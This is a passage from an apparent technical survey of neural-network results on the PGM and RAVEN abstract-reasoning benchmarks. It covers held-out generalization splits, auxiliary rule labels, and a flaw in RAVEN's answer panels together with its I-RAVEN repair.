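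Scores also depend on the number and type of rules in a puzzle. On the neutral test, WReN solved 68.5% of puzzles with one triple and 51.1% of those with two. All the puzzles in the two splits that withhold pairs have at least two triples, so scores there should be lower even if the splits withheld nothing. On neutral puzzles with a single triple, WReN solved 78.3% of those about lines and 46.2% of those about shapes, which gives it an advantage on the held-out line-type test, where every puzzle has a rule on lines. The splits also differ in how much a network can gain from the answer panels alone. The context-blind network that scored 22.4% on the neutral test scored 18.4% on interpolation and close to chance on several of the other splits.

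Comparing the drop from validation to test allows for some of these differences, but it can also mislead. A network that guesses at random scores about 12.5%, so the better a network does in validation, the further it can fall. On held-out shape-colour, WReN fell from 59.1% to 12.5%, a drop of 46.6 points. With auxiliary training, in which it also learned to name the rules, objects and attributes in each puzzle, it fell from 85.2% to 13.0%, a drop of 72.2 points, although it was no worse at the withheld rules.

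A better baseline would be the score of a network trained on neutral puzzles and tested on the same held-out test set, so that only the training differed. The comparison would still depend partly on luck in what the designers withheld, because they drew the seven triples, the 40 pairs of triples and the four pairs of attributes just once each. With only four pairs of attributes, the score could change considerably depending on whether any of them includes shape size, the hardest attribute for WReN.

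## How neural networks have scored on the PGM splits

Barrett and colleagues compared several networks on the neutral split, then ran the best one, the Wild Relation Network (WReN), on all eight splits. WReN extends the Relation Network, an earlier design that compares objects in pairs.

### How WReN scores an answer

A small image-processing network first turns each panel into a vector, a list of numbers that describes it, and tags the vector with the panel's place in the puzzle. To judge answer panel *k*, WReN puts it together with the eight context panels, which gives a set *X*ₖ of nine vectors. It then calculates a score:

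*s*ₖ = *f*(Σ *g*(*y*, *z*)), summing over all pairs *y*, *z* in *X*ₖ

Both *g* and *f* are small neural networks. The network *g* takes two panels and produces a vector that can describe how they are related, for instance that one has more shapes than the other. WReN adds up these vectors over all pairs, and *f* turns the total into a single score. WReN repeats this for each of the eight answer panels, using the same *g* and *f*, and chooses the panel with the highest score.

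Because each score depends on only one answer panel, WReN cannot compare the answer panels to find their most common attribute values, which is the clue that Wang and Su's way of making wrong answers leaves behind. A weakness of the design is that a rule such as XOR involves three panels at once, so no single pair is enough to check it, and *f* has to reconstruct the pattern from the total. XOR was WReN's hardest rule. Among neutral puzzles with only one rule, WReN solved 53.2% of those with XOR and 64.7% of those with OR.

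| Network | Neutral test score |
|---|---|
| WReN | 62.6% |
| Wild-ResNet (ResNet-50, scoring each answer separately) | 48.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 42.0% |
| LSTM (takes in the panels one after another) | 35.8% |
| Four-layer image-recognition network | 33.0% |
| Context-blind ResNet-50 | 22.4% |

Scoring the answers separately raised ResNet-50's score by six points. WReN, which also scores them separately, did nearly 15 points better than this improved ResNet-50, so most of its advantage over the original ResNet-50 probably comes from comparing panels in pairs. The simplest image-recognition network scored only about ten points higher than a network that never received the question.

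WReN generally scored lower on puzzles with more triples, but it scored higher on puzzles with four triples (48.4%) than on those with three (44.5%). Barrett and colleagues suggest that a fourth triple makes a puzzle more complex but also adds evidence for the right answer.

### WReN on the held-out splits

The next table gives WReN's scores with and without auxiliary training (explained in the following subsection). The context-blind scores are for a network without auxiliary training.

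| Split | WReN, validation | WReN, test | Context-blind, test | WReN with auxiliary training, validation | WReN with auxiliary training, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 63.0 | 62.6 | 22.4 | 77.2 | 76.9 |
| Interpolation | 79.0 | 64.4 | 18.4 | 92.3 | 67.4 |
| Held-out pairs of triples | 63.9 | 41.9 | 15.0 | 74.5 | 56.3 |
| Held-out attribute pairs | 46.7 | 27.2 | 12.7 | 73.4 | 51.7 |
| Held-out triples | 63.4 | 19.0 | 11.6 | 80.0 | 20.1 |
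| Extrapolation | 69.3 | 17.2 | 14.1 | 93.6 | 15.5 |
| Held-out line-type | 59.5 | 14.4 | 14.4 | 78.1 | 16.4 |
| Held-out shape-colour | 59.1 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 85.2 | 13.0 |

On the held-out line-type and held-out shape-colour splits, WReN's scores matched the context-blind network's to the first decimal. WReN solved 59% of the familiar puzzles in both splits, so it had learned to use the grid, but what it had learned did not help when the rule governed a new attribute. The exact match is a coincidence, but with 200,000 test puzzles the sampling error is only about a tenth of a point, so even a one-point advantage would have been visible.

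Barrett and colleagues rank the splits by the drop from validation to test, which makes extrapolation the worst. As the previous section explained, that measure penalises a network for doing well in validation. An alternative is to ask what share of its above-chance accuracy a network keeps:

(test − 12.5) / (validation − 12.5)

By this measure, WReN keeps 78% on interpolation, 57% on pairs of triples and 43% on attribute pairs, but only 13% on held-out triples, 8% on extrapolation, 4% on line-type and 0% on shape-colour. The wide gap between attribute pairs and held-out triples separates new combinations of familiar triples from rules applied to attributes they never governed in training. Extrapolation is among the low scores, although only its attribute values are new.

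Barrett and colleagues conclude from the two splits with held-out pairs that WReN had learned to combine rules and attributes rather than simply memorising whole structures. Its score of 27.2% on attribute pairs is weak evidence for this, since a model could score about 25% by finding one of the two rules and guessing. Its score of 41.9% on pairs of triples supports the conclusion better.

### Teaching a network to name the rules

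Auxiliary training, in which a network also names the rules, objects and attributes in a puzzle, relies on PGM's record of the triples. Along with its scores for the answer panels, the network produces twelve numbers between 0 and 1, one for each digit of the puzzle's merged code. The training program then minimises a combined error:

*L* = *L*(answer) + β *L*(labels)

The first term measures the network's error in choosing an answer, and the second measures its error on the twelve digits. Barrett and colleagues set β, the weight of the second term, to 10. During testing, the network still receives only the panels.

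Auxiliary training helped most where the test combined familiar triples in new ways. WReN's score rose from 27.2% to 51.7% on held-out attribute pairs and from 41.9% to 56.3% on held-out pairs of triples. The 51.7% score is well above what a network would get by finding one rule and guessing. Barrett and colleagues suggest that training a network to name rules and attributes leads it to represent them separately, which makes them easier to recombine.

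The other held-out splits hardly benefited from the labels. On extrapolation, WReN's validation score rose from 69.3% to 93.6%, while its test score fell from 17.2% to 15.5%. On shape-colour, its validation score rose by 26 points and its test score by half a point. The labels may even have made matters worse on that split by further training the network to ignore the colour of shapes.

WReN's own labels suggest where it went wrong. It chose the right answer 87.4% of the time when it labelled a puzzle's rules, attributes and objects all correctly, and 34.8% of the time when any label was wrong. The difference was much larger for rules (86.8% when labelled correctly, 32.1% when not) than for attributes (79.5% and 49.0%) or objects (78.2% and 62.2%). Barrett and colleagues take this to mean that identifying the rule is the critical step. The evidence is only correlational, since a confusing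 puzzle would make both the labels and the answer harder to get right.

The gains from auxiliary training are unlikely to come from clues in the answer panels. The context-blind network, which sees only those panels, scored lower on the neutral split with auxiliary training (13.5%) than without it (22.4%).

However, working out the rules is a large part of what Raven's test measures, and a network with auxiliary training is given the rules of more than a million puzzles. Its score is therefore evidence of how well it can recognise and combine rules that someone has already identified for it.

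### From 62.6% to 98.0% on the neutral split

In 2020 Jahrens and Martinetz nearly solved the neutral split without any labels. They started from WReN and changed it step by step.

| Change (cumulative) | Neutral test score |
|---|---|
| WReN as published | 62.6% |
| A different safeguard against overfitting | 82.3% |
| Three rounds of comparison | 84.3% |
| Magnitude encoding of grey levels | 96.4% |
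| A different optimiser | 98.0% |

The largest gain came from a routine change to how WReN was trained. Its designers had used dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training so that it doesn't rely too heavily on any of them. Jahrens and Martinetz instead penalised large weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts. This removed more than half of the errors without changing the network's design. WReN's score in 2018 therefore reflected its training as much as its capacity to solve matrix puzzles.

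The Multi-Layer Relation Network (MLRN) is named for its extra rounds of comparison. WReN adds the results for all pairs into one total. MLRN adds them separately for each panel to produce a new description of that panel, including its relations to the others, and then compares these descriptions in pairs. This helped most with XOR, where accuracy on single-rule puzzles rose from 69.2% to 78.1%.

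Magnitude encoding addressed a problem of perception. Jahrens and Martinetz suspected that the image-processing layers were losing the exact shades before the network could compare panels. They replaced each pixel's grey level *x*, on a scale from −1 to 1, with 20 numbers:

*x*ⱼ = exp(−(*x* − *c*ⱼ)² / 2σ²)

Each *c*ⱼ is a reference shade, and *x*ⱼ is largest when the pixel's shade is close to *c*ⱼ, so different shades activate different inputs. Accuracy on single-rule puzzles about colour rose from 71.8% to 93.8%, which suggests that the network could already reason about colours but had not been able to distinguish them.

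MLRN's 35-point gain over WReN on the neutral split did not carry over to the two held-out splits that Jahrens and Martinetz tried, both of which test new values. MLRN scored 57.8% on interpolation and 14.9% on extrapolation, slightly lower than WReN on each. Jahrens and Martinetz had chosen their settings for the neutral split, and they left open whether tuning on the other splits would help.

### Later networks

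The following table lists held-out scores from 2018 to 2025. It draws on *Slot Abstractors*, *Dynamic Inference with Neural Interpreters* and two more recent papers. *Advancing Generalization Across a Variety of Abstract Visual Reasoning Tasks* (Małkiński and Mańdziuk, 2025) introduces a network called PoNG and compares it with six others on every split. *Johnny* (Song and Yuan, 2025) reports scores for one network with and without labels for the rules. A dash marks a split without a reported score.

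| Network | Neutral | Interpolation | Pairs of triples | Attribute pairs | Triples | Line-type | Shape-colour | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WReN (2018) | 62.6 | 64.4 | 41.9 | 27.2 | 19.0 | 14.4 | 12.5 | 17.2 |
| MXGNet (2020) | 66.7 | 65.4 | 43.3 | 33.6 | 19.9 | 16.7 | 16.6 | 18.9 |
| MLRN (2020) | 98.0 | 57.8 | – | – | – | – | – | 14.9 |
| SCL (2020) | 87.1 | 56.0 | 76.6 | 79.6 | 23.0 | 14.1 | 12.6 | 19.8 |
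| MRNet (2021) | 93.4 | 68.1 | 55.3 | 38.4 | 25.9 | 30.1 | 16.9 | 19.2 |
| Neural Interpreter (2021) | 77.0 | 70.5 | 45.2 | 36.6 | 20.0 | – | – | 19.4 |
| ARII (2022) | 88.0 | 72.0 | 64.1 | 50.0 | 32.1 | 16.0 | 12.7 | 29.0 |
| PredRNet (2023) | 97.4 | 70.5 | 67.8 | 63.4 | 23.4 | 27.3 | 13.1 | 19.7 |
| Slot Abstractor (2024) | 91.5 | 91.6 | 78.3 | 63.3 | 20.4 | 16.7 | 14.3 | 39.3 |
| DRNet (2024) | 99.1 | 83.8 | 78.1 | 93.7 | 48.8 | 27.9 | 13.1 | 22.2 |
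| PoNG, with labels (2025) | 98.1 | 75.2 | 97.7 | 92.1 | 46.1 | 16.9 | 12.6 | 19.9 |
| Johnny, without labels (2025) | 99.0 | 87.3 | 45.5 | 30.5 | 23.8 | 27.5 | 13.3 | 18.8 |
| Johnny, with labels (2025) | – | 92.2 | 98.0 | 98.0 | 28.5 | 27.0 | 14.0 | 13.0 |

Małkiński and Mańdziuk list ARII's interpolation score as 57.8%, but *Slot Abstractors* lists it as 72.0%. The lower figure may be a copying error, since 57.8% is also MLRN's score on that split.

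#### New combinations

Networks have made the most progress on the two splits that withhold pairs. The Scattering Compositional Learner (SCL), an early success, reached 79.6% on attribute pairs and 76.6% on pairs of triples. It divides the description of each panel into groups of numbers and applies the same small network to every group, so it can treat one attribute much like another.

Not every network designed for recombination did this well. The Neural Interpreter sends information through a set of reusable modules, which it is meant to rearrange for new problems. It scored 36.6% on attribute pairs, only 2.5 points more than a standard vision transformer (a common image-recognition design) in the same setting. VAE-WReN, which gives WReN panel descriptions whose numbers tend to track separate properties, scored 36.8%, compared with 27.2% for WReN. It also scored much higher in validation,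 at 70.1% compared with 46.7%. Both networks kept a little over 40% of their above-chance validation accuracy on attribute pairs, so VAE-WReN had learned the familiar puzzles better but was no better at transferring what it had learned.

Song and Yuan provide the clearest evidence of what labels contribute. Adding labels raised the basic version of Johnny from 45.1% to 98.0% on pairs of triples and from 29.3% to 98.0% on attribute pairs. Their method learns a vector for every possible label and trains the network to match the patterns it extracts from a puzzle to the right vectors. They acknowledge that this requires listing all the labels in advance, which PGM's small set of rules allows.

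The best version of Johnny without labels solved 99.0% of neutral puzzles but only 30.5% of those that combined two familiar attributes in a pairing held out from training.

Networks can score well without labels, though. *Slot Abstractors* compares only networks trained without them, and the best scores are 78.3% on pairs of triples and 63.4% on attribute pairs, each roughly double WReN's. DRNet, which merges the outputs of two image encoders, reached 93.7% on attribute pairs, but Małkiński and Mańdziuk's comparison does not indicate whether it used labels.

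#### New values

On interpolation, scores rose from 64.4% to about 92%. The Slot Abstractor's 91.6% is slightly higher than its neutral score. The network first divides each panel into objects. It then updates a description *s* of each object *i* using the other objects *j*:

*s*ᵢ′ = Σⱼ *w*ᵢⱼ *s*ⱼ, where *w*ᵢⱼ is proportional to exp(*q*ᵢ · *k*ⱼ / √*D*)

Here *q* and *k* are learned summaries of the objects' features, such as their size and shade, and *D* is a fixed scaling number. The formula leaves out some learned transformations. In an ordinary transformer, the features would also enter through *s*. In the Slot Abstractor, *s* starts out with only the objects' positions, and the features affect only the weights *w*. Later layers can therefore learn that an object in one place resembles an object in another without receiving their sizes and shades. In principle, a relation learned this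 way should also hold for new sizes and shades.

The network's vision module had already been exposed to the withheld values, so its scores on these two splits are not strictly comparable with the others. Johnny, whose design included no such exposure, still reached 87.3% on interpolation without labels, so interpolation between familiar values is no longer a serious obstacle.

Extrapolation is still difficult for neural networks. Most score between 15% and 22%, including some that answered nearly all questions in the training range correctly. The Neural Interpreter, for example, scored 91.8% on the validation set and 19.4% on the test set. The best results are the Slot Abstractor's 39.3% and ARII's 29.0%. Labels again seem to hurt performance, since the basic version of Johnny fell from 18.7% to 13.0% with them.

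PoNG scored only 19.9%, even though it includes the rescaling step of Webb and colleagues, which had greatly improved extrapolation in their simpler puzzles. However, only two of PoNG's four parallel pathways apply the step. Absolute sizes and shades can still reach the final score through the other two, and training doesn't discourage the network from using them if they help. The result shows that adding the step to a network is not enough, but it doesn't rule out success with a network that relies on the step throughout.

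#### Rules on new attributes

Scores on the held-out triples split barely rose for years, from 19.0% for WReN in 2018 to 20.4% for the Slot Abstractor in 2024. DRNet and PoNG then reached 48.8% and 46.1%, more than double the earlier scores.

Networks score even lower when training contains no rules on an attribute. MRNet, a 2021 network that examines panels at several scales, has the highest scores on held-out line-type (30.1%) and held-out shape-colour (16.9%). Most of the later networks in the table scored within two points of chance on shape-colour.

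Lines may be easier because PGM draws each type of line in the same place every time, so an XOR on line types depends only on which marks are present. Training on XORs of shape positions, which depend on which cells are occupied, could partly prepare a network for that, but not for XORs of shape colour.

The Slot Abstractor separates relations from features, but this does not guarantee that it can also handle new attributes, because it learns its summaries *q* and *k* in training. If the colour of shapes never matters in training, nothing makes the summaries encode it, and the later layers then have no colour relation to work with.

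Results on a related dataset suggest that networks can sometimes handle a new attribute. In 2019 PGM's designers published Visual Analogy Problems (VAP), in which the top row shows a relation in one attribute and the solver must apply the same relation to another attribute in the bottom row. Each problem has four answer choices, so chance is 25%. Małkiński and Mańdziuk report that PoNG scored 81% when shape colour was new to the bottom row and 78% when line type was. It scored 12.6% and 16.9% on the corresponding PGM splits.

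VAP puzzles are easier in one respect, because the top row shows the relation that the bottom row must follow. Their wrong answers also differ from PGM's. In the version that Małkiński and Mańdziuk used, every answer choice completes the bottom row with some relation, so a network must use the top row to decide which relation is correct. This could make networks less likely to learn shortcuts tied to a single attribute. If so, networks fail on PGM partly because such shortcuts are enough to solve its training puzzles.

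### Why the harder splits are under-used

Many researchers have reported scores on only some of the splits. The comparison in *Slot Abstractors* excludes networks that have no score on any held-out split, but only six of the eleven it includes have scores on all eight splits. Among the held-out splits, researchers most often test interpolation and extrapolation, and most often skip the two that withhold every rule on an attribute. *Dynamic Inference with Neural Interpreters* deliberately left out both of those.

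One reason is PGM's size, which Małkiński and Mańdziuk call a bottleneck. Each split requires training a network from scratch on its own 1.2 million puzzles. Jahrens and Martinetz needed 27 hours on four graphics cards to train MLRN once, so one run on each of the eight splits would take nine days at that rate. One run per split may not be enough, because about half of their runs with magnitude encoding settled at a lower accuracy than the others under the same settings.

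PGM puzzles can also contain too many objects for some models to process. Each panel can hold up to 16 objects, so the eight context panels and one answer panel can hold 144 in total. OCRA, a predecessor of the Slot Abstractor, compares every pair of objects and then every pair of those comparisons. According to *Slot Abstractors*, it ran out of memory on PGM even when processing one puzzle at a time on an 80-gigabyte graphics card.

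Training takes so much compute that small differences in the table are also harder to trust. The Slot Abstractor's scores, for example, come from a single trained network per split. Song and Yuan go further and argue that scores near 50% are too low to establish which network is better. That seems too strong, because with 200,000 test puzzles even a one-point difference is far larger than the sampling error. The main uncertainty is how much a score would change if researchers trained the same network again.

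Researchers still usually use the neutral split, even though scores on it have had little room to improve since 2020. *Beyond Task-Specific Reasoning* (2025), for example, presents one generative model for several kinds of visual puzzle and uses only the neutral split of PGM to train and test it.

Eren, Ezquerro and Özdenizci (2026), in *Object-Centric Differentiable Logic Networks for Abstract Visual Reasoning*, still describe networks as falling from near-perfect scores to near chance on extrapolation and the held-out attributes. The description fits the 2025 scores for shape-colour and, more loosely, for extrapolation, but is somewhat too harsh for line-type, where several networks score close to 30%. All these scores come from networks trained on PGM's own puzzles, so they are weak evidence of how general-purpose AI models would perform.

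Eren and colleagues cite earlier work for their description and test their own network on smaller tasks. In one, a network trains on five objects and must then judge whether two objects from a set of 95 others are the same or different. Their network scored 98.6%, where chance is 50%. The Slot Abstractor had scored 96.4% on the same task, but only 14.3% on PGM's held-out shape-colour split. Success with unfamiliar objects and a single relation is evidently a poor predictor of performance on PGM's harder splits.

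## How RAVEN puzzles are generated

A PGM panel contains shapes in a grid, centred lines, or shapes over lines. A group at the University of California, Los Angeles, designed RAVEN (Relational and Analogical Visual rEasoNing) to be more visually varied, with panels in seven fixed arrangements. RAVEN's design is easier to establish than PGM's because the group published its generator and Yang and Kunda inspected the code for their survey.

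### The image grammar

A grammar of English divides a sentence into phrases and the phrases into words. RAVEN's generator relies on an image grammar, which divides a panel in much the same way. The result is a tree with five levels:

1. **Scene:** the whole panel.
2. **Structure:** the way the panel divides into parts, such as left and right.
3. **Component:** one of those parts, with its own rules.
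4. **Layout:** the slots in a component where objects can appear. Number and position belong to this level.
5. **Entity:** a single object, with a type, a size and a colour.

A program can create an image by working down the tree from the scene. At some points it picks one branch at random, and at others it follows every branch. For example, it picks only one structure for a scene, but if that structure is left-right, it follows the branches for both the left and right components.

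Yang and Kunda found, however, that RAVEN's designers had written seven particular trees into the code instead of letting the program choose branches at random. The grammar could also describe other panels, such as one with a grid of objects on each side. Researchers call the seven arrangements configurations or layouts. A layout in this sense covers the whole panel, unlike the fourth level of the tree.

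| Layout | Components | Slots for objects | Rules per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center | 1 | One in the middle | 4 |
| 2x2Grid | 1 | Four | 4 |
| 3x3Grid | 1 | Nine | 4 |
| Left-Right | 2 | One on each side | 8 |
| Up-Down | 2 | One above and one below | 8 |
| Out-InCenter | 2 | One large, with one small inside it | 8 |
| Out-InGrid | 2 | One large, with four small inside it | 8 |

Some slots in a grid may be empty. Each component has its own independent rules, so a Left-Right puzzle is in effect two puzzles side by side. For example, the shapes on the left might grow along each row while those on the right get darker.

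Yang and Kunda argue that these layouts don't differ much in structure from PGM's panels. PGM's lines resemble the Center layout, its shapes resemble 3x3Grid, and its shapes over lines resemble the two-component layouts.

### Four rules

| Rule | What happens along each row | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | The value stays the same | Three squares |
| Progression | The value rises or falls by a regular step | Two, three, then four objects |
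| Arithmetic | The third value is the sum or difference of the first two | One object, three objects, then four |
| Distribute three | The same three values appear in every row, in any order | Triangle, square, circle |

For position, arithmetic works on sets of slots. For example, the third panel may have objects in every slot occupied in either of the first two panels.

RAVEN's "distribute three" rule is the same as PGM's "consistent union". RAVEN has no AND rule, and PGM does not count "constant" as a rule. Adding numbers of objects is new in RAVEN, since "figure addition" in Carpenter's list means joining pictures together.

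The rules apply to number, position, type, size and colour. As in PGM, number and position cannot both have their own rule in the same component. *A-I-RAVEN and I-RAVEN-Mesh* (Małkiński and Mańdziuk, 2024) treats every rule as applicable to every attribute, but Yang and Kunda's inspection of the code suggests that type is an exception. They count 15 combinations of rule and attribute, excluding constants. Number, size and colour have three each, and position has four because its two set operations count separately. That leaves two for type, presumably progression and distribute three, because arithmetic on shapes, such as adding a triangle to a square, has no obvious meaning.

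### A puzzle in the Center layout

Li (2025), in *A Study of Rule Omission in Raven's Progressive Matrices*, lists five object types (triangle, square, pentagon, hexagon and circle), six sizes from 0.4 to 0.9, ten shades from white to black, and eight orientations. If orientation is ignored, a Center panel can therefore have only 5 × 6 × 10 = 300 different appearances.

The following example uses all four rules. Number and position are constant because there is only one slot. Type follows the distribute-three rule, size follows a progression of one step, and colour follows arithmetic. The third shade in each row is the sum of the first two, on a scale from 0 (white) to 9 (black).

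| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | Square, size 0.4, shade 2 | Pentagon, size 0.5, shade 3 | Circle, size 0.6, shade 5 |
| **Middle** | Pentagon, size 0.6, shade 1 | Circle, size 0.7, shade 6 | Square, size 0.8, shade 7 |
| **Bottom** | Circle, size 0.7, shade 4 | Square, size 0.8, shade 2 | *Missing: pentagon, size 0.9, shade 6* |

The bottom row lacks a pentagon, its sizes have reached 0.8, and its first two shades add up to 6, so the right answer is a pentagon of size 0.9 and shade 6. A square of the same size and shade would break only the rule for type. RAVEN's original generator makes its wrong answers like this, by changing one attribute of the right answer.

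The shapes may also be rotated at random, which does not affect the answer. In *Abstract Spatial-Temporal Reasoning via Probabilistic Abduction and Execution*, Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2021) present a system that can draw the missing panel itself. One of its drawings had a different rotation from the official answer, and they reasonably counted it as correct.

### How many rules a puzzle has

Yang and Kunda give four rules for each RAVEN puzzle: one for number or position, and one each for type, size and colour. Małkiński and Mańdziuk give an average of 6.29 and a maximum of eight. The figures agree if the four rules apply to each component. Three layouts have one component and four have two, and every layout has the same number of puzzles, so the average is

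(3 × 4 + 4 × 8) / 7 = 44 / 7 ≈ 6.29

Małkiński and Mańdziuk compare this average with PGM's 1.37 rules per puzzle, but the comparison exaggerates the difference because only RAVEN's figure includes constant rules, which leave an attribute unchanged. The seven layouts have 11 components, and eight of these have a single slot, so their number and position can't change. Leaving out those eight constants reduces RAVEN's average to 36 / 7, or about 5.1. If the generator picks each available rule equally often, slightly under four rules per puzzle on average involve any change, which is still well above PGM's figure.

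### What a solver can take for granted

RAVEN puzzles have more rules than PGM puzzles, but they are easier in one respect. Type, size and colour always have a rule, so the solver never has to work out which of them matter. Only orientation and uniformity (whether the objects in a component must look alike) serve as noise, whereas in PGM any attribute without a rule can be a distraction.

This regularity also makes RAVEN's rule labels less informative. As in PGM, the code for a puzzle merges all its rules into one string of digits. Kim, Shin and colleagues (2020), in *Few-shot Visual Reasoning with Meta-analogical Contrastive Learning*, point out that the digits for type, size and colour are always 1, so a network learns nothing from predicting them. This may partly explain why auxiliary training, which helped WReN on PGM, lowered several networks' scores on RAVEN. Małkiński and Mańdziuk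 report overcoming the problem with a more precise code for the rules.

Unlike PGM's rules, RAVEN's run only along the rows. (Li's definitions mention rows and columns, but Yang and Kunda found only rows in the code.) A solver can therefore treat a RAVEN puzzle as a set of rows. Zhuo and Kankanhalli (2020), in *Solving Raven's Progressive Matrices with Neural Networks*, used this to train a network without giving it any correct answers. They completed the bottom row with each of the eight answer panels, then trained the network to output 1 for the top two rows and 0 for these eight. The correct row follows the same rules as the top two, so its output should stay higher than the other seven. The network chose the right answer 28.5% of the time, more than twice the chance rate.

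### A much smaller dataset

RAVEN has 70,000 puzzles, 10,000 for each layout. Of these, 42,000 are for training, 14,000 for validation and 14,000 for testing. Each PGM split has 1.42 million puzzles, and its training set is about 29 times as large as RAVEN's.

Małkiński and Mańdziuk say that researchers moved towards RAVEN and its revised versions because these datasets require much less computing power. But a low score may only mean that a network had too few training examples. Their survey reports that ARNe, an extension of the WReN network, did worse than simple baselines on RAVEN but improved substantially when its designers made the dataset five times larger. They could do this because RAVEN's generator is public.

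### Training on one layout and testing on another

RAVEN's designers proposed training a network on one layout and testing it on another, rather than providing held-out splits like PGM's. They trained on Center and tested on three of the two-component layouts. They also tested transfer in both directions between Left-Right and Up-Down, and between the two grids.

Małkiński and Mańdziuk note that such a test changes how the puzzles look but keeps the same rules and attributes. For example, a network might train on a progression in the size of a central shape and then have to detect it in a shape on the left. If the arithmetic rule never applies to type, the Center layout allows only 3 × 4 × 4 = 48 ways of assigning rules to type, size and colour. Each would appear about 125 times in 6,000 training puzzles if all were equally common.

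Number and position can change only in a grid, so a network trained on Center and tested on 2x2Grid would encounter new rules. The designers avoided this problem in the pairs of layouts they chose, but the layouts in each pair still differ in other ways. Left-Right puzzles have twice as many rules as Center puzzles, and 3x3Grid puzzles can have more objects than any 2x2Grid puzzle.

Zhuo and Kankanhalli ran these tests with ResNet-50, which they had first trained on ordinary photographs. They compared it with DRT, the RAVEN designers' model, which arranges its calculations according to each puzzle's tree.

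| Trained on | Tested on | DRT, familiar layout | DRT, new layout | ResNet-50, familiar layout | ResNet-50, new layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center | Left-Right | 51.9 | 40.0 | 60.8 | 43.7 |
| Center | Up-Down | 51.9 | 35.5 | 60.8 | 41.4 |
| Center | Out-InCenter | 51.9 | 38.8 | 60.8 | 43.7 |
| Left-Right | Up-Down | 41.1 | 38.1 | 61.0 | 57.2 |
| Up-Down | Left-Right | 43.6 | 39.5 | 63.8 | 59.2 |
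| 2x2Grid | 3x3Grid | 40.9 | 38.7 | 35.9 | 35.6 |
| 3x3Grid | 2x2Grid | 43.7 | 39.1 | 40.1 | 34.7 |

Both models lost little accuracy between similar layouts, but they lost 12 to 19 points when moving from one component to two. Zhuo and Kankanhalli compare the larger drop to a primary-school pupil struggling with a high-school exam.

These puzzles have RAVEN's original answer panels, which give away the correct answer. A network could carry that shortcut from one layout to another, so the networks may have transferred less of what they had learned than they seem to have. Zhang and colleagues, who include four of RAVEN's five designers, trained models on 2x2Grid alone, using both the original puzzles and I-RAVEN, a version with the same grids but repaired answer panels. Comparing the two sets of results provides a way to check for the shortcut. The table shows four of their networks, with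 averages for the six layouts other than 2x2Grid. CoPINet contrasts the answer panels with one another, and SRAN compares whole rows and columns.

| Network | RAVEN, 2x2Grid | RAVEN, other layouts | I-RAVEN, 2x2Grid | I-RAVEN, other layouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 25.1 | 24.8 | 14.3 | 13.0 |
| ResNet with DRT | 39.6 | 30.2 | 14.3 | 13.1 |
| CoPINet | 61.6 | 51.5 | 31.1 | 21.5 |
| SRAN | 38.8 | 11.7 | 38.3 | 27.5 |

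On the original puzzles, ResNet did about as well on new layouts as on the familiar one. On I-RAVEN it was close to chance on both, so it had probably transferred the shortcut.

Zhang and colleagues go further than the I-RAVEN results support when they conclude that networks such as SRAN learn only the visual appearance of the puzzles and no form of abstraction. Most of the networks barely learned the training layout from its 6,000 puzzles, so they had little to transfer. CoPINet and SRAN learned more, and kept about 48% and 58%, respectively, of their above-chance accuracy when tested on the other layouts.

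Kim and colleagues trained CoPINet on Center puzzles with triangles, squares and hexagons, then tested it on puzzles that had both new layouts and new shapes (pentagons and circles). It scored between 18.75% and 30% on the six new layouts. New shapes alone had already reduced its score on Center to 25% or 48.75%, depending on a training setting, so the effect of the layout is unclear. All these scores are multiples of 1.25%, which suggests a test of only about 80 puzzles.

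Zhang and colleagues' own system, PrAE, provides the clearest evidence that a new layout can cause problems of perception. It has RAVEN's rules built in and uses a neural network only to recognise objects. After training on 2x2Grid in I-RAVEN, it scored 85.4% on that layout and over 96% on Left-Right and Up-Down, but only 60.7% on Out-InGrid, where small shapes lie inside a large one. RAVEN records every object, so the researchers could check what the network had recognised. Between 2x2Grid and Out-InGrid, its accuracy fell from 73% to 41% on sizes and from 96% to 71% on types. Since the system's rules were the same throughout, these recognition errors probably caused most of the loss on Out-InGrid.

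## The flaw in RAVEN's answer choices and its repair

RAVEN's wrong answers have the same weakness as those in Wang and Su's program. Each is a copy of the right answer with one attribute changed, so a solver can find the right answer without looking at the grid.

### Finding the answer without the grid

The Center puzzle in the previous section has a pentagon of size 0.9 and shade 6 as its answer. A set of answer panels made in RAVEN's way might look like this:

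| Answer | Type | Size | Shade | Changed attribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pentagon | 0.9 | 3 | Shade |
| 2 | Square | 0.9 | 6 | Type |
| 3 | Pentagon | 0.7 | 6 | Size |
| 4 | Pentagon | 0.9 | 8 | Shade |
| 5 | Pentagon | 0.9 | 6 | None (right answer) |
| 6 | Circle | 0.9 | 6 | Type |
| 7 | Pentagon | 0.5 | 6 | Size |
| 8 | Pentagon | 0.9 | 1 | Shade |

Six panels show a pentagon, six have size 0.9 and five have shade 6. Only answer 5 has all three of these values.

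Counting how often each attribute value appears reveals the right answer in almost any set built this way. Two wrong answers with the same change would be identical, so each new value appears only once. The right value of an attribute is therefore the most common one unless all seven wrong answers change that attribute.

Yang and Kunda describe the answer set as a star, with the right answer at the centre and a line from it to each wrong answer. Li says instead that the wrong answers often break several rules at once. Yang and Kunda's account is more likely to be right, since they inspected the generator's code.

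### Why the design seemed sound

Every wrong answer in such a set satisfies all the rules but one. A solver who works from the grid and overlooks the rule for shade in the example therefore cannot choose between answers 1, 4, 5 and 8. Yang and Kunda say that this design makes the wrong answers as distracting as possible, because a solver must identify every rule to be sure of the answer. Wang and Su had wanted the same property in their puzzles for people.

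People taking a short test have little chance to discover the shortcut, because nobody tells them which of their answers were right. A network trained on RAVEN gets 42,000 puzzles with the right answer marked. Any method that predicts the marked answer reduces the network's errors, and comparing the eight answer panels is much easier than working out up to eight rules.

According to Yang and Kunda, two research groups found the flaw independently. Both kept RAVEN's grids and replaced the answer panels. One group produced I-RAVEN (short for Impartial-RAVEN and sometimes called Balanced-RAVEN), and the other produced RAVEN-FAIR.

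### I-RAVEN's repair

I-RAVEN's generator picks three attributes and one new value for each. It splits the correct answer into two versions, one with the original value of the first attribute and one with the new value. It then splits both versions on the second attribute and the resulting four on the third, which gives eight answers. Li calls this method the Attribute Bisection Tree.

If the new values for the pentagon puzzle are square, size 0.7 and shade 3, the answers are:

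| Answer | Type | Size | Shade | Attributes changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pentagon | 0.9 | 6 | 0 (right answer) |
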